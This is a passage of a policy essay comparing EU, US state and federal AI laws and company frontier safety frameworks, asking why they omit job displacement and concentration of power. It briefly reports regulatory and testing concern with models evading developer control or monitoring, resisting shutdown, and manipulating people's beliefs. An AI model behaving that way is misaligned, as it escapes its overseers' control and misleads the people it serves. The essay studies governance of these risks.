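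The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put a system on the market without adequate safeguards against such images, so the ban is a pre-deployment rule for general tools as well as for nudification apps.

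Legislators hurried to ban a form of misuse with identifiable victims and delayed the rules on work. The ban supports the claim that pre-deployment rules cover foreseeable misuse more than diffuse social change, but the delay supports it only a little. The postponed rules also cover medical devices and other products that can injure people in discrete incidents, and the Commission's main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The employment rules would not have required a study of displacement even if they had started on time.

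Other parts of the amendment, however, could help with harms that emerge only across thousands of decisions. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment widened the legal basis on which companies may process personal data to detect bias, and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The delay does more to weaken the experts' argument that other laws would cover what the Code left out. They had pointed to the Act's rules on AI systems as one of the better places to deal with discrimination. The duties on frontier models have applied since August 2025, and the year's grace that the AI Office gave signatories has ended. But a company can sell a tool for sorting job applications for another year before the Act's bias checks apply to it, though ordinary discrimination law already does.

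In March 2025, the third draft of the Code of Practice included non-consensual intimate images on its optional list, alongside risks to democratic processes and the environment. Twenty-one months later, an outright ban covered them. Legislators could describe the banned images in a sentence, and developers can test whether a system will produce them, but nobody has yet written an equivalent description of harm to democratic processes or the environment.

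## State and federal frontier AI laws in the United States

The EU defines systemic risk broadly, but developers can use one phrase in the definition to exclude job losses. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes them in several ways. It comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since copied the definition almost word for word, and a bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted for Congress in 2026 reportedly uses the same casualty and dollar figures.

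SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

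California's Act does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A company must describe how it reviews test results before deciding whether to release a model, but it sets its own thresholds. California's duty to look for attacks is therefore weaker than Europe's, where a company that signs the Code of Practice must withhold a model until the risk is acceptable. Test results can still affect a release in California, because a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law.

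### The definition, clause by clause

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on a frontier model, or its release of one, would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
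- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The Act excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form outside an AI model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model materially contributed. A fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

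Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a biology student through making a pathogen and releasing it in a railway station, which could kill several hundred people. Suppose the developer also expects employers to use the model to replace 200,000 junior office workers who each earn $60,000 a year. The lost wages would total $12 billion a year, twelve times the Act's money threshold.

| Condition | Help with a biological weapon | 200,000 lost jobs |
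|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Yes | Probably |
| Model materially contributes | Yes | Probably |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Yes | No |
| More than $1 billion in property loss | Not needed | $12 billion, but arguably not property |
| Single incident | Yes, one release of the pathogen | No |
| Listed conduct | Yes, expert-level help with a weapon | No |
| Exclusions | Apply only if similar information is public | Make no difference |
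| Catastrophic risk | Yes | No |

The exclusion for public information is the main uncertainty in the biological case. A model that only repeats a textbook poses no catastrophic risk under the Act. But the exclusion covers only information available from sources other than foundation models, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same help. California's rule is stricter on this point than the EU's, under which a risk may fall outside the definition if older models also pose it.

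The property condition is the most open to argument for the lost jobs, but a court would probably treat the $12 billion as lost income rather than lost property. Lawyers for the workers could argue that an employment contract qualifies because the Act counts intangible property. They could add that legislators expressly excluded one financial loss, the fall in share values, and would have excluded wages too if they had wanted to. But most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any lawful reason. They have no right to next year's wages, and a graduate whom nobody hired has no contract.

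The single-incident condition is harder to meet, because thousands of employers making separate decisions over several years are not one incident on any ordinary reading. The lawyers might argue that the model's release was the incident, but the model must also do something on the list, and preparing accounts is not on it.

That list would exclude job losses even without the single-incident condition. If a bank installed the model and dismissed 20,000 employees in one morning, with combined wages of $1.2 billion a year, the dismissals would have a date, a place and identifiable victims. The risk would still not count as catastrophic, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped its user's control. The Act therefore leaves out job losses because they are lawful as well as because they are diffuse.

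Two million lost jobs would fail the same conditions as 200,000, just as Rehnquist's hospital closures would have needed no impact statement no matter how many patients died. This is strong evidence that small size alone doesn't explain why pre-deployment rules omit diffuse harms.

Most ways of concentrating power also fall outside the definition. If a company's executives use a model to gain lasting control of a market or a government, the model is doing what its developer wants, so it is not evading its developer's control. The definition would cover the executives' plan only if it involved another kind of listed conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, and caused enough deaths or damage in a single incident. A federal agency that lawfully used a model to watch the whole population would be exempt.

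The Act does mention labour, but in a separate part about CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The 14-member group that plans the cluster must include three representatives of labour organisations. It must also study the state's technology workforce and recommend fair ways to strengthen it, including a role for the cluster. The study need not examine how AI models affect employment, and developers don't have to wait for it before releasing a model. The whole part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

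### What changed between drafts

SB 53 replaced a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether anyone used the model for critical decisions. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency and that policymakers, when choosing which risks to cover, consider those that go beyond what earlier technologies already posed.

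Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put many of the group's recommendations into SB 53. The 8 July 2025 text, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. It counted damage to "rights in money or property", and the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

The committee's amendments that month made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 and requiring yearly independent audits from 2030. They also removed "rights in money", a phrase that might have given lawyers a slightly better argument about wages.

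By September, the bill no longer required audits, and its maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold was $500 million, up from $100 million in the version from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill also had new exclusions for public information and share values. In its second analysis, the committee described the cuts as a response to opponents' concerns.

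The September text also kept "single incident" but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups had called listing all three contradictory and said it was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The committee's summary of the cuts mentions narrower definitions but doesn't explain this one. The trade groups' objection is the most likely reason.

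The change could matter for crimes whose harm adds up across many victims, such as large frauds. If a model running without supervision cheated 60,000 people out of $20,000 each, the total would be $1.2 billion. Under the July text, this would plainly have been a single scheme. Under the final text, the developer could argue that it was 60,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. Even the July wording would not have covered lost jobs, because it also required one of a list of dangerous capabilities, which did not include ordinary office work.

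Legislators also narrowed SB 53's coverage of misuse. In July the list included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a criminal who closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, even though such misuse is foreseeable.

The final text received little public debate. It went into print less than a week before a hearing on 11 September, where the committee heard two witnesses from each side for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

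The legislators were aware that AI could affect jobs. Both committee analyses draw on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose category of systemic risks includes labour market disruption. The September analysis calls the potential implications for labour displacement and inequality "profound". However, the Act's findings mention catastrophic risks only from malicious uses and malfunctions.

The same analysis counts workforce displacement among the harms that had already happened and describes loss of human control as less established. If legislators had been waiting for evidence, they would have regulated workforce displacement first. They may instead have accepted weaker evidence for disasters because a disaster could kill many people before better evidence arrived, which is how the analysis presents the dilemma. That is a reasonable ground for covering loss of control, but it does not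 explain why the laws don't even require developers to report on workforce displacement, which was already visible.

Unions do not seem to have made it a condition of their support. The California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, which represents service workers, both backed the September bill. Anthropic also backed the bill and told the committee that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did.

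### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It required independent audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that uses much of the California text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise dropped the audits and whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

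Illinois restored the audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two state laws.

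| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Threshold | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Single incident and listed conduct | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
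| Duty to study effects on jobs or communities | None | None | None |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company has met its duties on frameworks and reports. Those frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, so the auditor would have no grounds to object if a company had studied nerve agents carefully but had not studied employment at all.

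New York comes closest to imposing a duty about power. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement about itself. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more. These disclosures could help officials see who controls a powerful model, but the developer does not have to consider how much power the model might give those owners over other people.

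New York has also made its law easier to broaden. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must report every year from 2028 and may recommend any change to the Act. California's Department of Technology must also make yearly recommendations, but SB 53 limits them to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department can therefore suggest that the law cover more companies, but its yearly review does not extend to which harms count as catastrophic.

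These three laws will probably affect how developers act elsewhere too. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 per cent of the country's population but 40 per cent of its AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026), so a developer is unlikely to write separate frameworks for everyone else. At the signing, the Illinois sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, adapted the proverb about teaching a man to fish: "Teach AI to fish, though, and it might just empty the whole river." Her law would not cover that outcome, which is a good example of structural harm because the AI would be doing exactly what someone had taught it to do.

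John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the conservative think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it applies just as well to employment. A state could require a developer to publish its own forecast of a model's effect on jobs without telling it what to conclude or whether to release the model. The three laws already require every frontier developer to list a model's intended uses, so a company that sells its model for bookkeeping must disclose that use, but it does not have to disclose what it expects to happen to bookkeepers.

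### Anthropic's draft federal bill

No federal law yet imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Politico report that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill under which the government could seek to stop the release or use of a model. The government would have to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

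Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. If they found such a risk, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Other federal agencies could not suspend it under this framework. The bill would also override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation, the areas where New York and Illinois have gone furthest.

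Critics call the draft autocratic and accuse Anthropic of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The objection to the figures is weak, because three state legislatures had already adopted them and a government that can stop a product needs some threshold for doing so. The word "imminent" is more open to criticism. In the railway station example, the testers know that the model can help a student make a pathogen, but they don't know of any student who plans to. The risk is foreseeable and material, so California's duties apply. A judge might still find that it is not imminent, and by the time someone is known to be planning an attack, the developer may have published the model's weights.

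Evaluators may also lack independence from the developers they assess. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule for auditors and also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even without a bonus for a favorable result.

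The draft can reasonably be defended. SB 53 gives California no power to block a model, but this bill would give the federal government that power. Stopping a product is more drastic than demanding a report about it, so a higher standard of proof is normal, and requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. A single national law would also spare developers from following several state laws. Anthropic made that point when it supported SB 53, telling the California committee that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

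None of the reported triggers concerns jobs, communities or the concentration of power. The 200,000 lost jobs would fail the same conditions as in California, and would also have to be imminent. A slow change in hiring might never count as imminent, since at no point is a large part of the harm about to happen. The draft does limit the government's power over developers by restricting which officials can stop a model, but that restriction does not protect the public from developers.

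### The bills in Congress

Three other proposals would go further than Anthropic's. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

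Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, much as carmakers need an EPA certificate before they sell a car. Environmental review requires a federal decision for officials to study, and approval would provide one, but Congress would still have to tell them to study employment.

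The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could be liable if its AI agent damaged a stranger's computer, but not if its bookkeeping software worked so well that a firm stopped hiring. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which might give workers and schools more time to adjust even if officials imposed the limits for another reason. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months.

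According to Transformer, no trigger or duty in the three proposals concerns employment, communities or the concentration of power. Other bills would require employers to report layoffs caused by AI, but those reports would come after a model's release and from a company other than its developer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the listed traits are broad enough to cover existing systems. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

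The triggers in this bill are traits of AI systems, so they don't mention jobs, communities or power either. But a regulator would not have to prove that a system threatened a particular harm, and the single-incident problem would not arise. A ban would stop a superintelligent system from replacing workers or enriching a few owners, just as it would stop it from helping with a weapon. It would do much less about the 200,000 office jobs, which employers could cut using models already on sale, unless Reason is right about the ban's scope.

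## What AI companies test for before releasing a model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra because tests suggested the model could carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI did this under its own policy, as SB 53 does not let California block a frontier model.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises and largely remain so, although SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow one.

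### From a threshold to a delay

A company with a framework first chooses a risk, such as cyberattacks. It sets a threshold, meaning the abilities a model would need to make that risk much worse. Before release, it tests whether the new model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards and holds the release until it considers them good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each risk. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because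 a determined attacker would try to get the same performance.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. Shortly before, the company had an accident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run.

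In later tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a protected browser and built a working attack from them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests in tests, against 59 per cent for an earlier model. The company also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

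This duty is firm in the sense that a test result changed the release. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, so the people who can delay a product are also responsible for selling it.

### Three companies' lists

The three best-known frameworks overlap a good deal:

| Company | Version | Main risks tracked | If a model crosses a threshold |
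|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Anthropic applies its planned safeguards and reports on whether the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable |

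None of the three lists includes employment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions structural risks only in passing, as one way automated AI research could lead to severe harm. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds automatically counts as an acceptable risk. A model that could do all of a junior accountant's work would therefore pass, provided it stayed below the thresholds for hacking, manipulation and the other listed dangers. Google DeepMind has other policies for other risks, but this is the one it can use to hold back a model because of the risk of severe harm.

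Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so mass unemployment or a seizure of power could qualify. However, the policy's thresholds, which determine what Anthropic tests, are narrower than this definition.

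One of Anthropic's thresholds does concern power. It covers AI that could automate research in fields such as energy or weapons, partly because this might rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Once AI reaches this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with a model. None of the state laws requires anything like this. But Anthropic makes the recommendation for the whole industry and explicitly does not promise to follow it on its own.

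Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, though it did not lower any existing safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection is enough. All three companies' rules for misuse and accidents therefore account for competition, which is a structural problem, but their lists leave out most structural harms.

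Anthropic and OpenAI already measure whether AI can replace workers in one occupation, their own researchers. Anthropic's models would meet its threshold for automated research if they could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model would meet OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it were as useful to each of the company's researchers as a strong mid-career assistant. The companies fear that such models would make AI progress too fast to control, and neither policy treats the loss of the researchers' jobs as a harm. Still, the thresholds show that a developer can define a level of labour substitution and watch for it.

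### Jobs and persuasion under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria in its framework. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the threshold it applied to Astra matches the 2025 text almost word for word, so the criteria are probably still in use. Job displacement and mass persuasion do better on some than on others:

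| Criterion | Job displacement | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly | Partly |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Only on a very large scale | Hard to show |
| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Probably | Probably |
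| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or impossible to put right | Usually neither | Perhaps, in an election |

AI could affect jobs fairly directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A government or party could also use a model to persuade voters by holding a tailored conversation with each of several million people.

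Both effects are also probably new enough. In 2021, firms had accounting software and governments had staff who posted propaganda, but neither could spend a few dollars on AI that does a junior accountant's work around the clock or tailors its arguments to each person. OpenAI's baseline makes it easier to include effects on jobs than the EU's link to frontier capabilities does, because a developer cannot dismiss an effect just because last year's models could cause it too.

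Measuring social effects is harder, because a model's score on accounting tasks does not show how many jobs firms will cut. An experiment can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but not whether a campaign would change an election result. Tests for biological weapons risk have the same limit, since they measure a model's laboratory knowledge but not how many terrorists will try to use it. OpenAI accepts those tests because the knowledge itself is a large part of the danger.

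The 200,000 lost jobs that wouldn't meet California's definition would also fall far short of OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, since the lost wages would total $12 billion a year. Five million lost jobs at the same pay would total $300 billion a year, which might qualify because OpenAI counts "economic damage" and doesn't require a single incident. Many economists would object that employers would save the wages that workers lose, and that the economy as a whole might grow. OpenAI doesn't specify in its framework whether a loss to some people counts as damage when others gain.

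Job loss most clearly fails OpenAI's fifth criterion. Unemployment builds up over months or years, and governments can respond with measures such as benefits, retraining and taxes on the firms that gain. These remedies are imperfect. Economists have found that people who graduate into a recession earn less for about a decade, and a young accountant can't recover the early years of work she missed. But under OpenAI's criterion, a remedy counts if it is feasible, even if no one will provide it.

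The case for pre-release testing is stronger for election manipulation than for job displacement, because the winner takes office on a known date and may be hard to remove. A court can annul the vote, as Romania's did, but the annulment there considerably damaged public confidence. A slow decline in trust looks more like job displacement, because there is no election to annul.

Applied strictly, these criteria would also make it hard to justify tracking AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does track. OpenAI describes this risk as potentially irremediable but calls its severe consequences "hard-to-predict", while the criteria require an identifiable causal path. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a very fast acceleration could defeat every other safeguard, so the company should prepare before it knows exactly how that would happen. An equally cautious reading could include a lasting concentration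 of power, which may also be impossible to reverse. The criteria leave room for judgement, which OpenAI has used to include self-improvement.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a reason to hold back a model. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company graded each model's persuasion risk from low to critical and could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. In August 2024 it graded GPT-4o medium because text written by the model had shifted people's political opinions more than human-written text in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall.

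The April 2025 version removed the persuasion category. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria, without specifying which criteria, and that many of these risks required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead rely on its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The limits still affect someone running a propaganda campaign, but a high persuasion score no longer delays a release.

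Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company had added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, a category for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a way to test for manipulation with human participants. Researchers record each person's attitude on a subject, then randomly assign the person to a comparison without AI, a model explicitly told to manipulate, or a model not told to. Afterwards they measure the attitude again and observe what the person does. The method separates how well manipulation works from how likely a model is to manipulate. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for significant but less extreme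 risks in weapons and in AI research and misalignment, but not in manipulation.

OpenAI then had to assess manipulation again, because it is one of the four risks that the EU Code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its duties in California and the EU, lists the risk but gives no severity levels for it, although the Code requires measurable levels for all four risks. The public document is only a summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the AI Office may have seen more. But OpenAI also says it is in the early stages of assessing manipulation and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing before it.

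OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, money and an audience that laboratory tests don't include, and a company can watch for suspicious patterns once people use the model. But a cyberattack also needs an attacker and a target, and OpenAI still tests for cyberattack capability before release. Monitoring also helps little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model privately. Google DeepMind's experiment is an imperfect guide to elections, but it gives the company evidence it can act on before release.

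Even Google DeepMind's threshold covers only part of what people fear from persuasive AI. It classes manipulation as misuse, so it applies when someone sets out to manipulate others. If millions of people asked the same few models for advice and their opinions gradually became more similar, the threshold wouldn't apply, because nobody would have misused a model. The first draft of the EU Code had mentioned such an effect.

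OpenAI's compliance document lists only the four mandatory risks. It has no separate categories for economic security, concentration of power, or democratic processes apart from manipulation, all of which the Code gives as examples. This is some evidence that companies are not seriously studying those examples, though one company's summary can't show what every signatory has filed.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for such documents that any developer may copy, also became less specific. The August 2025 version listed economic security and concentration of power among the risks to review. The November version kept "society as a whole" but dropped the examples, so a developer using it would have to think of employment on its own.

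### What an outside auditor would check

Outside audits could make companies' risk assessments more reliable, but they would not necessarily make them broader. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. They compare four categories of risk across the policies of seven large companies, the state laws and the EU Code:

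| Category | Company policies | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

"Emergent social phenomena" are harms that arise from people's interaction with AI and are neither clear misuse nor a clear malfunction. Examples include addiction, emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. These resemble the harms in the lawsuits over addictive social media. No source of rules in the comparison fully covers this category, and the two state laws omit it.

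Brundage and colleagues include these effects in their proposed audits but leave out structural risks, because they want auditors to concentrate on harms that can be "directly linked" to something a company did or failed to do. This excludes economic transformation, the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI, and the danger that power cuts will do more damage in an economy that depends on AI. They do not oppose auditing structural risks, and they suggest that requiring companies to disclose more could help.

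Their standard makes sense for deciding whether a company caused a harm. If unemployment rises, an auditor cannot tell from OpenAI's records how much of the rise came from OpenAI, its competitors or high interest rates. But if a company publishes a forecast of its model's effect on bookkeepers, an auditor can still check whether the company used its own sales data honestly and whether it left out inconvenient results. Financial auditors similarly check a bank's assumptions about a recession without deciding who would be to blame for one.

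Brundage and colleagues also tested their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The categories covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI or did little harm. This is good evidence that the categories don't miss a common type of incident. It can't show that they cover diffuse change, because a change such as a slow fall in graduate hiring would rarely produce an incident to record.

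### Economic research and statements about power

The companies also study diffuse effects, sometimes in detail, but outside the release decision. In February 2025 Anthropic launched its Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with its Claude models to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In the first edition, about 36 per cent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. People worked with the model in 57 per cent of cases and handed it the task in the other 43 per cent. In an edition from September 2025, businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software handed it the task in about 77 per cent of cases.

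These figures are useful to economists, but they come from people using a model after its release, so they could not have informed the decision to release it. They also record tasks rather than jobs. If an accountant asks Claude to reconcile a ledger, the index doesn't show whether her firm has just hired an assistant for her or decided not to. Anthropic funds outside research on such questions through its Economic Futures Program, and in October 2025 it published a list of policies governments could consider, from training grants to a tax on the use of AI models.

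Before releasing a model, OpenAI can run its GDPval benchmark, from September 2025, which covers realistic work from 44 occupations, including accounting. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, it advertised that the model matched or beat the professionals in about 71 per cent of comparisons. This pre-release measurement had an obvious bearing on employment. OpenAI could have set a score above which it would warn governments or publish a forecast of the effect on jobs, but its framework contains no such threshold.

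In a policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists "workforce and economic transition" among its priorities, under a separate heading from frontier model safety. Its first principle is "democratization". The agenda may influence what OpenAI asks of legislators, but it does not make a model's release depend on any measure of workers' prospects or how widely power is shared.

The companies' guidelines for model behaviour come closer to a safeguard against concentrated power. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse, and AI could remove that check by doing their work. Legitimacy depends on how someone gains power, whether that power remains accountable, and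 whether they act openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also has principles against using the company's models to undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life.

A model's refusal can work against a general who asks for help planning a coup, but it does little to stop a company from gaining control of a market by selling a good product. Each of the company's requests to the model looks like ordinary business, and Anthropic's constitution treats seeking legitimate advantage as part of normal life. Neither company's guidelines specify a test result on power concentration that would stop a release.

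None of the indices, grants or policy proposals can delay a release either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven main points about the launch of Astra, from cyberattacks to the model's ability to evade monitoring. One covered Astra's behaviour in workplaces, where OpenAI had tested whether it would destroy data or make unauthorised payments, but none mentioned the effect on employment.

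## Attempts to bring jobs, communities and power into AI rules

OpenAI released Astra without forecasting its effect on employment, and no law required a forecast. Several researchers think omissions like this come from defining AI safety too narrowly.

### Work, accumulated harm and coups

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, although the greatest immediate risk may be to people's agency and economic dignity at work. They say AI makes scarce skills plentiful, so people who sell those skills earn less or lose their jobs, while investors, who live on capital rather than wages, are largely unaffected. They cite research on online job markets which found that weekly posts for writing and coding work fell by 21 per cent compared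 with posts for manual work after ChatGPT appeared.

Although Hazra and colleagues want AI safety to cover effects on work, they mostly want governments to help people adapt. Their remedies include better unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties for people whose work companies use to train models. They doubt that slowing AI down would help, since development might move elsewhere. They want developers to build in safeguards against job displacement, but they don't propose any test that a model must pass before release.

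Hazra and colleagues expect the objection that safety research should deal only with catastrophes, where the stakes are highest. They answer with an argument from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writers on existential risk imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, could also build up until they pass a critical threshold. A country with secure jobs and trusted newspapers might recover from a large cyberattack, but the same attack might bring it down after ten years of unemployment and misinformation. Testing a model's hacking ability would not show how fragile the country had become.

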